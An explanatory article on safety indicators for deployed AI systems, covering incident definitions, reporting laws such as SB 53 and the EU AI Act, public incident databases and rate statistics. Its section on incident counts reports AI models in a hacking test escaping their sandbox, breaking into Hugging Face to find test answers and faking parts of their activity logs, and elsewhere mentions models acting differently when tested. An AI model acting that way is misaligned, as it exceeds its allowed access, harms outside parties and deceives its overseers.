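# Safety indicators for deployed AI systems: incident counts, remediation times, drift flags and bias findings

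## What a safety indicator is, and why accuracy is not enough

A safety indicator is a measured quantity that helps an organisation check whether a system it runs is still operating safely. Each indicator is tied to a specific claim about why the system is safe, and the claim is in doubt when the indicator crosses a set threshold. For an AI system, the indicator might be the number of emergencies that a hospital's triage software rates as routine each month, the share of a chatbot's conversations that contain instructions for self-harm, or the number of days between the discovery of a fault and a working repair. Chemical plants and airlines have tracked such indicators for many years. Operators of AI systems started later and agree much less about which ones to track.

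Most of the figures on a company's dashboard are key performance indicators (KPIs), a broader category than safety indicators. A KPI is any number that an organisation tracks regularly to judge how something is going, such as revenue, response time or customer satisfaction. Accuracy, the share of a system's outputs that are correct, is also a KPI. AI developers have this figure available more often than any other, and it looks enough like a measure of safety that people mistake it for one.

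### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a clinic's software sorts 1,000,000 patient messages a year. In the first year, it sorts 99.5% of them correctly and makes 5,000 errors. After an update, it sorts 99.6% correctly and makes 4,000 errors. Most errors send a billing question to the wrong clerk, but a few file a report of chest pain under billing. If these dangerous errors rose from 10 in the first year to 100 in the second, the software became more dangerous even though its accuracy improved. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts a misrouted billing question and a misfiled report of chest pain as one error each.

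Whether the update did more harm than good depends on how much worse a dangerous error is than an ordinary one. If an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and a dangerous error a weight of *w*, the weighted total is 4,990 + 10*w* for the first year and 3,900 + 100*w* for the second. The two are equal when *w* is about 12, so if a missed heart attack is more than about 12 times as bad as a misrouted bill, the old version was better. Making this comparison requires counting the two kinds of error separately.

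Engineers in safety-critical fields count different kinds of error separately. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) evaluates monitors that check the images used by a vision system for landing aircraft and reject those the system cannot handle safely. Each monitor gets three scores: the proportion of dangerous images it catches, the proportion of dangerous images it lets through (the "residual hazard"), and the proportion of safe images it wrongly rejects. The third score is needed because a monitor that rejected every image would let no danger through but would be useless.

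Even a total that weights errors by severity can hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine driving software that halves road deaths overall but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would refuse to call that software safe. Koopman and Widen conclude that safety means satisfying a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one, and if that is right, no single number can measure it.

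Developers measure accuracy mostly before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that these tests take place largely in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in deployment.

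Measuring accuracy is harder after release because it requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome to check an output against. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, the error may not be discovered until the patient returns a year or two later, and it may never be discovered if the patient moves away. Rao and colleagues report that ground truth in live use is often late, expensive or missing. An accuracy figure for a running system is therefore usually an estimate from some of its cases, and it may describe a version that the operator has since replaced.

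Harm can also follow from a correct output. Suppose the triage software correctly reports a low chance of pneumonia, and a tired nurse reads this as a general all-clear and sends home a patient with a blood clot in the lung. An accuracy measure would still count the output as correct. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between people's reliance on a system and the reliance that independent evidence would justify. A long run of good answers can widen the gap, since severe failures may be too rare to correct people's trust. On this account, a more accurate system could make its users less likely to catch the remaining errors. The paper offers the idea as a way of organising the problem and does not estimate how common it is, although it cites experiments in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations.

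The nurse's mistake happened outside the model but inside the system. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is the model together with its data sources, filters, tools and interface, and the people and procedures around it. A component can do its job while the system around it becomes more dangerous, as happened with San Francisco's robotaxis. When a robotaxi could not interpret a scene, it stopped where it was. This is a reasonable way to avoid a crash, but some robotaxis stopped in the way of emergency crews. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports from the city's emergency responders of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74 from the fire department. Nobody definitively showed that any of these events injured a person, but delaying a fire engine still creates a risk that a count of collisions leaves out.

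### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident, in the most widely used sense, is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure led to harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It covers direct and indirect harm of four kinds: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights and of certain legal protections; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for cases where harm was plausible but has not happened, including near misses.

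Other bodies define harm differently. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, harm means physical injury to people. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses the term "loss", which also includes property damage and injury to animals. A driverless car that damages an empty parked van has caused a loss under UL 4600 but no harm under ISO 26262. Such differences are one reason public incident totals are hard to compare.

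An incident count also means little without its exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Dividing the count by the exposure gives a rate. Twelve incidents in ten thousand conversations is a rate a thousand times higher than twelve in ten million. Depending on the system, exposure may be measured in miles, patients, conversations or decisions.

Safety engineers also distinguish lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, such as injuries, from leading indicators, which measure conditions thought to precede harm, such as safeguards that fail when tested. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises chemical plants to keep one of each for every important control. For a chatbot's content filter, the leading indicator might be the share of planted harmful requests that the filter blocks in a weekly test, and the lagging indicator might be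 the number of harmful answers that reached users. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) gives two reasons not to rely on failure data alone. Such data prompts improvement only after something has gone wrong, and whether a failure ends in a minor event or a catastrophe often depends on chance.

Near misses are hard to classify as leading or lagging. HSE counts them as lagging, because a control has already failed by the time one occurs. Some engineers treat them as leading, because a run of them suggests that something worse is coming. Both are reasonable, since the classification depends on whether the indicator is meant to track failed safeguards or injuries.

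An indicator can be timely and still measure the wrong hazard. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel led by James Baker examined the company's safety practices. One of its main findings, according to Hopkins (2009), was that companies should not treat measures of personal safety as measures of process safety. Personal safety covers accidents such as falls and cuts, which have different causes from the leaks, fires and explosions that process safety covers. A refinery can therefore have few falls and still be close to an explosion. Similarly, a drop in the number of rude replies from a chatbot is no evidence about whether it leaks medical records.

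### The definition under UL 4600

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to keep "safety performance indicators". The most exact definition of the term comes from *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, two engineers who work on self-driving cars. They had noticed that people were applying the term to any number that seemed credible. Their definition has five parts.

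A safety indicator needs a metric, such as incidents per million kilometres or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. The evidence for it must be measurements, not figures worked out from theory. It also needs a threshold, because the same value can be acceptable in one system and not in another. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough in a car whose other sensors catch what it misses, but inadequate in a car without them, so the 1% has no meaning for safety until someone sets a limit for that car. Comparing the metric with the threshold gives a true-or-false result, which must bear on a definite claim, such as "the car detects pedestrians reliably at night". That claim must belong to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

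Koopman and Kane give ride smoothness as an example of a number that fails the test. Passengers like a car that corners gently, so smoothness is a useful KPI. It may correlate with safety, since jerky control could be a symptom of something that also causes crashes. But unless the safety case contains a claim that a rough ride would falsify, smoothness remains a KPI rather than a safety indicator.

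Waymo's trouble with school buses illustrates the definition. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the US road safety regulator NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 documented cases in which the company's driverless cars passed stopped buses in Austin. The claim "the cars always stop for a school bus that is showing its signals" has a threshold of zero, so the first case falsified it. The 19 cases alone cannot refute the weaker claim that the cars pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do, because testing that claim requires the number of stopped buses the cars met. Koopman and Kane insist on naming the claim because the same count can refute one claim but not another.

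In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall to update its software. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. That is a new claim and needs its own indicator. The NTSB went on to investigate a further incident on January 12 along with the earlier ones.

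Some claims allow for a certain number of failures. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not refute it, since this may be the one allowed. Only the history of the whole fleet, rather than of any individual car, can show whether there are too many incidents.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a violated indicator of this kind falsifies its claim, but one that has not been violated does not prove it, because the claim may be failing in ways the metric does not detect. A safety case also contains far too many claims for each to have an indicator. UL 4600 does not accept a set made up only of lagging indicators, since an operator also needs some that predict mishaps. To check the set as a whole, the paper suggests recording every loss that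 occurred without a warning from any lower-level indicator, since each one means that the early warnings are in the wrong places.

The claim behind an indicator can also be weak. Koopman and Widen note that under UL 4600, the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means in it. An undemanding claim with a generous threshold still meets the definition of an indicator.

Work on other kinds of AI system describes much the same structure. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes an objective that applicants should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to ensure that their design assumptions hold. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats the lack of an absolute acceptance threshold for a metric as a gap in its own right, and does not accept "better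 than baseline" as a threshold. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds two items that the UL 4600 definition leaves out: the response required when a threshold is crossed, with a deadline, and the person or body with authority to resolve the matter. Both matter because an alarm cannot prevent harm if it comes too late for a safe intervention or if nobody has the power to act on it.

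### What practitioners monitor

Self-driving cars have a standard with a chapter on indicators, but most AI systems have nothing comparable. NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, is an attempt to describe what their operators do instead. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of the NIST AI Consortium. Total participation was over 250, according to the report. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. This work produced six categories of monitoring.

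| Category | What it measures | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Ground truth is scarce, and gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether outputs are clear and of high quality | Operators know little about who the users are or what they intend |
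| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | A model may behave deceptively when it is under observation |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Rules keep changing and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including effects on human flourishing | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

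Accuracy belongs in the first row. A dashboard that tracks only accuracy leaves out the other five rows, including the third, which covers cases like the nurse who misread a correct output.

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not tell an operator which numbers to choose. The report mostly records uncertainty on that question. One participant remarked, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." This is one person's comment, taken from notes, and the project was not a survey, so it cannot show how many practitioners would agree. But several of the reviewed papers make the same complaint, and one warns that the lack of standard metrics can produce misleading measures of performance. People seemed to know roughly what they wanted to measure for functionality but lacked good methods, while for compliance they were less sure what to look for. Participants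 asked for agreed baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Another participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

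## Incident counts: what is counted, by whom, and what is missed

Incident counts are counts of records, because nobody can count harmful events directly. For an event to be recorded, someone must notice the harm, realise that an AI system played a part in it, decide that it meets a definition, report it, and enter it in a register, and some events are missed at each of these steps.

Suppose a system causes 200 harmful events in a year, people notice 20% of them, and every noticed event reaches the register. The count is 40. The operator then repairs the worst faults and makes it easier to complain. The next year the system causes 120 harmful events, people notice half of them, and the count is 60. The count has risen by 50% even though the number of harmful events has fallen by 40%.

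The count equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the share of them that reach the register. In the example, the number of harmful events changed by a factor of 0.6 and the share by a factor of 2.5, so the count rose by a factor of 1.5, from 40 to 60. Those two counts alone aren't enough to separate the factors. Losses also multiply from step to step. If five steps each keep 80% of events, only about a third (0.8⁵) reach the register, even though no single step looks bad.

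### Where events drop out

Incident counts can miss harms that, unlike a car crash, the people affected may never notice. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. One entry is an allegation that a company's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants. Applicants who don't know they were scored can't complain about it. Harms to privacy and other rights are also easy to miss. Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that such harms are less obvious in any individual incident but add up to a lot.

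Someone who has noticed a harm may still not connect it with AI. A mother who hears her daughter's cloned voice on the phone and pays a ransom may report a fake kidnapping to the police without mentioning AI. Even when the use of AI is clear, the developer is often unknown. Booth reports that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. News stories about a scam on Facebook name Meta, which owns the platform, but rarely the tool that produced the fake video. A ranking of companies by incident count therefore partly reflects which companies are easy to name. The database may also count events that involved no AI. Many entries describe material as "purportedly" AI-generated because nobody has confirmed it.

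A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, passed both of these steps but did not meet the definition. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability in 2026, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models found a flaw in the one service that linked their closed environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they had reasoned that the test answers might be there. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Mission Local reports that 700 AI agents joined the attack.

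At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's law on the most powerful AI models. The public found out because the two companies chose to publish. According to KQED, no one in the state or federal government can say how often models have escaped in this way at companies that did not disclose it.

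### What the laws count

The OECD's definition of an incident covers four kinds of harm, however small, and doesn't require anyone to report them. Laws that require reporting set a much higher threshold, partly so that regulators don't receive more reports than they can handle.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The report is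 due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

These deadlines have had little practical effect so far. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new schedule applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date of August 2, 2026 seems unchanged. But it applies only to high-risk systems,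 and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed sections. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the Omnibus, the office now has sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and that it will receive serious incident reports.

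California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model;
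- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types.

The fourth kind of incident does not require an injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

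Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face break-in, and its known damage is far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds. The fourth is more debatable. The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, though KQED's article describes the law as excluding that sort of evaluation. According to Mission Local's summary, the research nonprofit METR also found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue from this that the event was reportable, but the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the count, took the view that it was not.

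Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws covering incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, starting on January 1, 2027.

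| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Any harm of four kinds | None | A definition only, with no duty attached |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident involving the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
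| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |

The same event can count as an incident under one rule but not under another. Atherton's list includes the reported wrongful arrest of a Florida fisherman after a false facial recognition match. A wrongful arrest violates a person's rights, so it is an incident under the OECD definition. It might be a serious incident in the EU once the high-risk rules apply. It doesn't count under SB 53, because face-matching software isn't the kind of model that law covers. Each regime's total therefore includes only the kinds of events that concerned its drafters.

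No official total appears to exist yet under any of these laws. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a portal where developers and members of the public can file SB 53 reports, but it gives no figures. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions that reach legislators may have trade secrets blacked out. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A low first figure will be hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

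The threshold may also move. In November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which summarises them, cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Mission Local describes several such events at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, none of them covered by SB 53. If California lowers the threshold, its count will jump the following year even if the models behave no worse, and a fair comparison would require reclassifying the old events under the new definition. More reports would also take more work to read, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026) identifies how to triage them as one of the state's open design choices.

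### What the public databases count

Because there are no official totals, most published statistics come from two databases built on news reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, uses both. The AI Incident Database had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Its human editors check each submission against a set threshold of AI involvement. This produces better records, according to the AI Index, but it is slow, and the coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile events.

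The OECD's monitor automatically gathers news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest month and more than the other database's total for all of 2025. Its six-month average was 326 incidents a month, which would come to about 3,900 a year, roughly eleven times the other database's total. A gap this large comes mostly from how the two databases are compiled.

The larger number also includes things that many readers would not call incidents. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 17,629 "incidents & hazards" in mid-September 2026. The entries its software had labelled as hazards included a warning from China's spy chief, a UN official's call for regulation, and a study comparing language models to a virus of the mind. The monthly figures in the AI Index come from a search restricted to incidents, so these warnings should not be in the 435. But one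 entry that the software labelled an incident is about Iowa's plans for spending settlement money from Meta. The underlying harm to teenagers had happened earlier.

Both databases show a steep rise, which is certainly due in part to greater attention. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told Booth that growing media scrutiny accounts for some of the increase, that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents, and that people submit only some of that coverage to the database. If the database had recorded a 55% larger share of events in 2025 than in 2024, its figures would be consistent with no increase in harm. Nobody has measured that share. According to the OECD monitor's page, incidents have also fallen as a proportion of all AI news, which suggests that press coverage of AI has grown even faster than incident counts. But a real incident rate would need to divide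 by how much people use AI, and news volume is a poor measure of that.

The totals for past years also keep changing. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 entries for events dating back as far as 2020. At least 35 of them are dated 2025, enough to raise the total of 362 that the AI Index had already published for that year by about a tenth. The most recent year in any such chart is the least complete because editors have had the least time to fill it in, so comparing it with earlier years makes a rise look smaller than it was or shows a fall that never happened.

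Atherton's roundup of those 148 entries describes how one cluster formed. Reports of AI-generated and manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to look more closely at the local press, and then to work backwards through earlier incidents that had received little or no coverage abroad. Going by the titles, about 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 entries in the category for political influence operations. That category is almost as large as the one for scams, which has 27 entries, but would have only 11 without Kosovo.

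Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company. The search was worthwhile because it preserved events that English-language news had missed. It also suggests how much is missing elsewhere, since a similar search in another small country might well turn up another 15, and nobody has done one for most small countries.

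### How well the MIT tracker's labels hold up

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies events already in the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own. A language model reads the reports behind each entry and assigns labels, including the severity of the harm, its cause, the type of risk, and the risk level under the EU AI Act. Readers need these labels to see which kinds of harm are growing, because the database groups robotaxi and chatbot incidents together.

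MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a first check of eight language models against human labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified the same 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on labels. The team compared the models' labels with these. For severity and EU risk level, it measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

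The two human reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. Several models did at least as well on severity, but 0.31 is a low score to match. The comparison also favoured the models, because the team scored them against labels that two people had discussed but scored each reviewer against the other's unrevised first labels. On EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the humans less than chance would predict.

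The team then rewrote the instructions for that task, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five classifications. The test used the same 10 incidents that the team had relied on to improve the instructions, so the result may not carry over to new ones. The sample is also so small that, where each incident gets a single label, changing one label moves the share of matches by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study, with some human-reviewed incidents held back for testing.

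Big shifts in the tracker's data are probably not due to this much error alone. Booth used the tracker to report that incidents involving malicious actors, mostly scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. Mislabelling is unlikely to produce an increase of that size, but it could produce a 10% rise in "severe" incidents.

### Duplicates and severity grades

Totals also depend on what counts as one event. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake in July 2026, and the AI Incident Database recorded this as a single entry. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin 19 times, which could count as 19 incidents or as one software fault. Counting by cause helps engineers fix faults, while counting by person affected comes closer to measuring harm. An operator can reasonably choose either, but if it switches partway through the year,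 its counts from before and after the switch can't be compared.

News-based databases also have to merge reports, because many outlets cover the same story. Human editors at the AI Incident Database combine these reports into one entry. The OECD monitor uses software to group articles about the same event, but this does not always work. On September 12, 2026, the monitor had two separate hazard entries that appear to describe the same public calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development.

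Severity grades can shift a published figure just as easily. Suppose an operator has 40 minor, 15 moderate and 5 severe incidents, and publishes a count of only the 20 that are moderate or worse. If a new reviewer grades ten borderline cases as moderate instead of minor, the count rises by half, to 30, with no change in what happened. Such a shift is quite plausible, given how far MIT's two reviewers diverged on severity. Written grading rules with examples reduce the problem, as does having the old and new reviewers grade the same batch of past incidents before the new one takes over.

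### What companies report about themselves

Surveys ask organisations about incidents directly, so they do not depend on journalists. The AI Index ran one with the consulting firm McKinsey in 2024 and again in 2025, using the OECD's definition of an incident. It covered several regions but not China. In both years, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident.

The survey figure can stay flat at 8% while the AI Incident Database rises 55% because the survey counts organisations and the database counts events, including voice-cloning scams by people whom business surveys don't reach. The 8% also covers only incidents that organisations noticed. A company that never checks its system's outputs can truthfully answer that it knows of no incidents, so the "no" answers include both safe operators and inattentive ones.

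The AI Index describes the number of incidents as increasing, because the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The share with one or two incidents fell from 42% to 29%, but the share with ten or more also fell, from 11% to 8%, which makes the overall increase less convincing. Using the midpoint of each range, and 12 for "ten or more", gives an average of about 4.3 incidents per affected organisation in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025, which is hardly a change. This estimate uses answers from only 8% of the sample.

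Organisations became less satisfied with how they handled incidents. The share rating their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share rating it "good" fell from 39% to 24%, while "needs improvement" rose from 13% to 21%. Their responses may have got worse, the incidents may have become harder to deal with, or organisations with more experience may judge themselves more strictly, which would be mildly encouraging. Self-ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and measured times to detect and fix problems would be better evidence.

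### When a rising count is good news

A rising count is good news when people have become better at noticing and reporting harm and the harm has not grown. A hospital that adds a one-click button for reporting errors in its triage software should expect more reports the next month, and should worry if none arrive. The same is true of a company that stops cutting bonuses over reported incidents. An operator needs some evidence about the share of incidents it catches to tell better reporting from an increase in harm.

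Severe incidents offer a rough check on whether a rise in reports reflects better reporting, because they are hard to miss. If reports of minor errors double while deaths and serious injuries stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation, provided that usage and definitions have not changed. The check is weak for systems that rarely cause severe harm, since a rise from two deaths one year to three the next may be chance.

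A better check uses two separate ways of finding incidents. Suppose the clinic's operator learns of 40 incidents in a year from users' complaints. Staff also audit a random sample of records without looking at the complaints and find 30 incidents, 6 of which users had complained about. Complaints therefore catch about 20% of incidents, so the 40 reported point to roughly 200 in all. The next year, users report 60 incidents and the audit again finds 30, but users had complained about 15 of those. Complaints now catch about half, which points to roughly 120 incidents in all. These are the figures from the example at the start, and the operator can now see that harm fell even though the number of reported incidents rose.

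The method assumes that an incident that leads to a complaint is no more likely than any other to turn up in the audit. If complaints and audits both mostly find conspicuous cases, they overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would have the same problem, since both depend on news reports and miss incidents that journalists don't cover.

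## Incident rates: exposure, baselines and chance

Even a complete count of incidents doesn't show whether a system is getting safer, because the count also grows with use. Dividing the count by a measure of use, or exposure, gives a rate that corrects for this. An operator can compare that rate with a baseline, such as last year's rate or, for self-driving cars, the rate for human drivers. The result still depends on which exposure measure and baseline the operator picks, and when incidents are rare, much of any difference may be due to chance.

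### Choosing the exposure

Suppose two companies each run a chatbot and count the conversations in which it gave dangerous medical advice.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a month | 50 | 60 |
| Users | 1 million | 2 million |
| Conversations | 10 million | 8 million |
| Incidents per million users | 50 | 30 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 5 | 7.5 |

A has a lower incident rate than B per conversation but a higher monthly rate per user, because A's users talk to it ten times a month and B's users only four times. Both rates are correct, and the right exposure depends on the safety claim. A claim that few users receive dangerous advice in a given month should be measured per user, and a claim that conversations rarely contain dangerous advice should be measured per conversation. An operator should choose the exposure before seeing the results, since it could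 otherwise pick whichever rate looks better.

For software that sorts or approves things, the natural measure of exposure is the number of decisions, but most decisions may carry no risk of the incident being counted. The clinic software described earlier misfiled 100 reports of chest pain among 1,000,000 messages, a rate of 0.01%. If only 5,000 of those messages reported chest pain, the rate among those 5,000 was 2%.

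The count also has to use the same unit as the exposure. Waymo's public crash data page gives an example. Two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, although each driver had a crash after 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its company records one crash per 100 miles. The driverless car appears to crash twice as often as the human drivers, although its record is the same as theirs. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes. In 2022, US police reports covered about 5.9 million crashes and 10.5 million crashed vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the second figure is the fair comparison for a robotaxi fleet.

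Some companies quote miles per crash instead of crashes per mile, which makes improvements hard to compare. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while an equal increase from 750,000 to 1,000,000 cuts it by only a quarter.

Some miles are also riskier than others. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report for the UK's Department for Transport, recommends splitting the data by the conditions that affect risk before comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. This makes the comparison fairer, but each group contains fewer incidents, so chance affects its incident rate more.

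### How chance affects small counts

A system that causes three serious incidents a year on average won't cause exactly three every year. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. Let μ be the expected count, which is the true rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of exactly *k* incidents is

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

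When the expected number of incidents per year, μ, is 3, the chance of no incidents is 5%, the chance of exactly three is 22%, and the chance of six or more is 8%. An unchanged system can therefore have no incidents one year and six in another.

An operator knows the incident count and wants the true rate. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the values of μ, the expected count, that fit the observed count reasonably well. For a count of three, the upper limit is 8.8, the value of μ at which three or fewer incidents would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is 0.6, the value at which three or more would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both limits by the exposure turns them into rates.

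| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper limit as a multiple of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.2 |

A count of zero also does not rule out a real risk. With a true rate *r* and *n* uses, the probability of no incidents is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* uses without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 test conversations could still give one in up to 0.3% of conversations, or 30,000 in 10 million. Likewise, the record alone supports a claim of at most one incident per 100 million kilometres only after about 300 million kilometres without one.

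The independence assumption is often doubtful for AI systems. All the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so one faulty update can cause a dozen incidents in a week. The Poisson formula gives too narrow an interval in this case because it assumes the incidents are a dozen separate pieces of evidence. Counting distinct causes as well as incidents helps, though somebody has to decide which incidents share a cause.

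### Waymo's serious-injury rate

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. That is 95% lower, or 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

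If the 55 fewer crashes are about 95% of what human drivers would have had, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about 3. The rates for individual cities also imply three Waymo crashes, with two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

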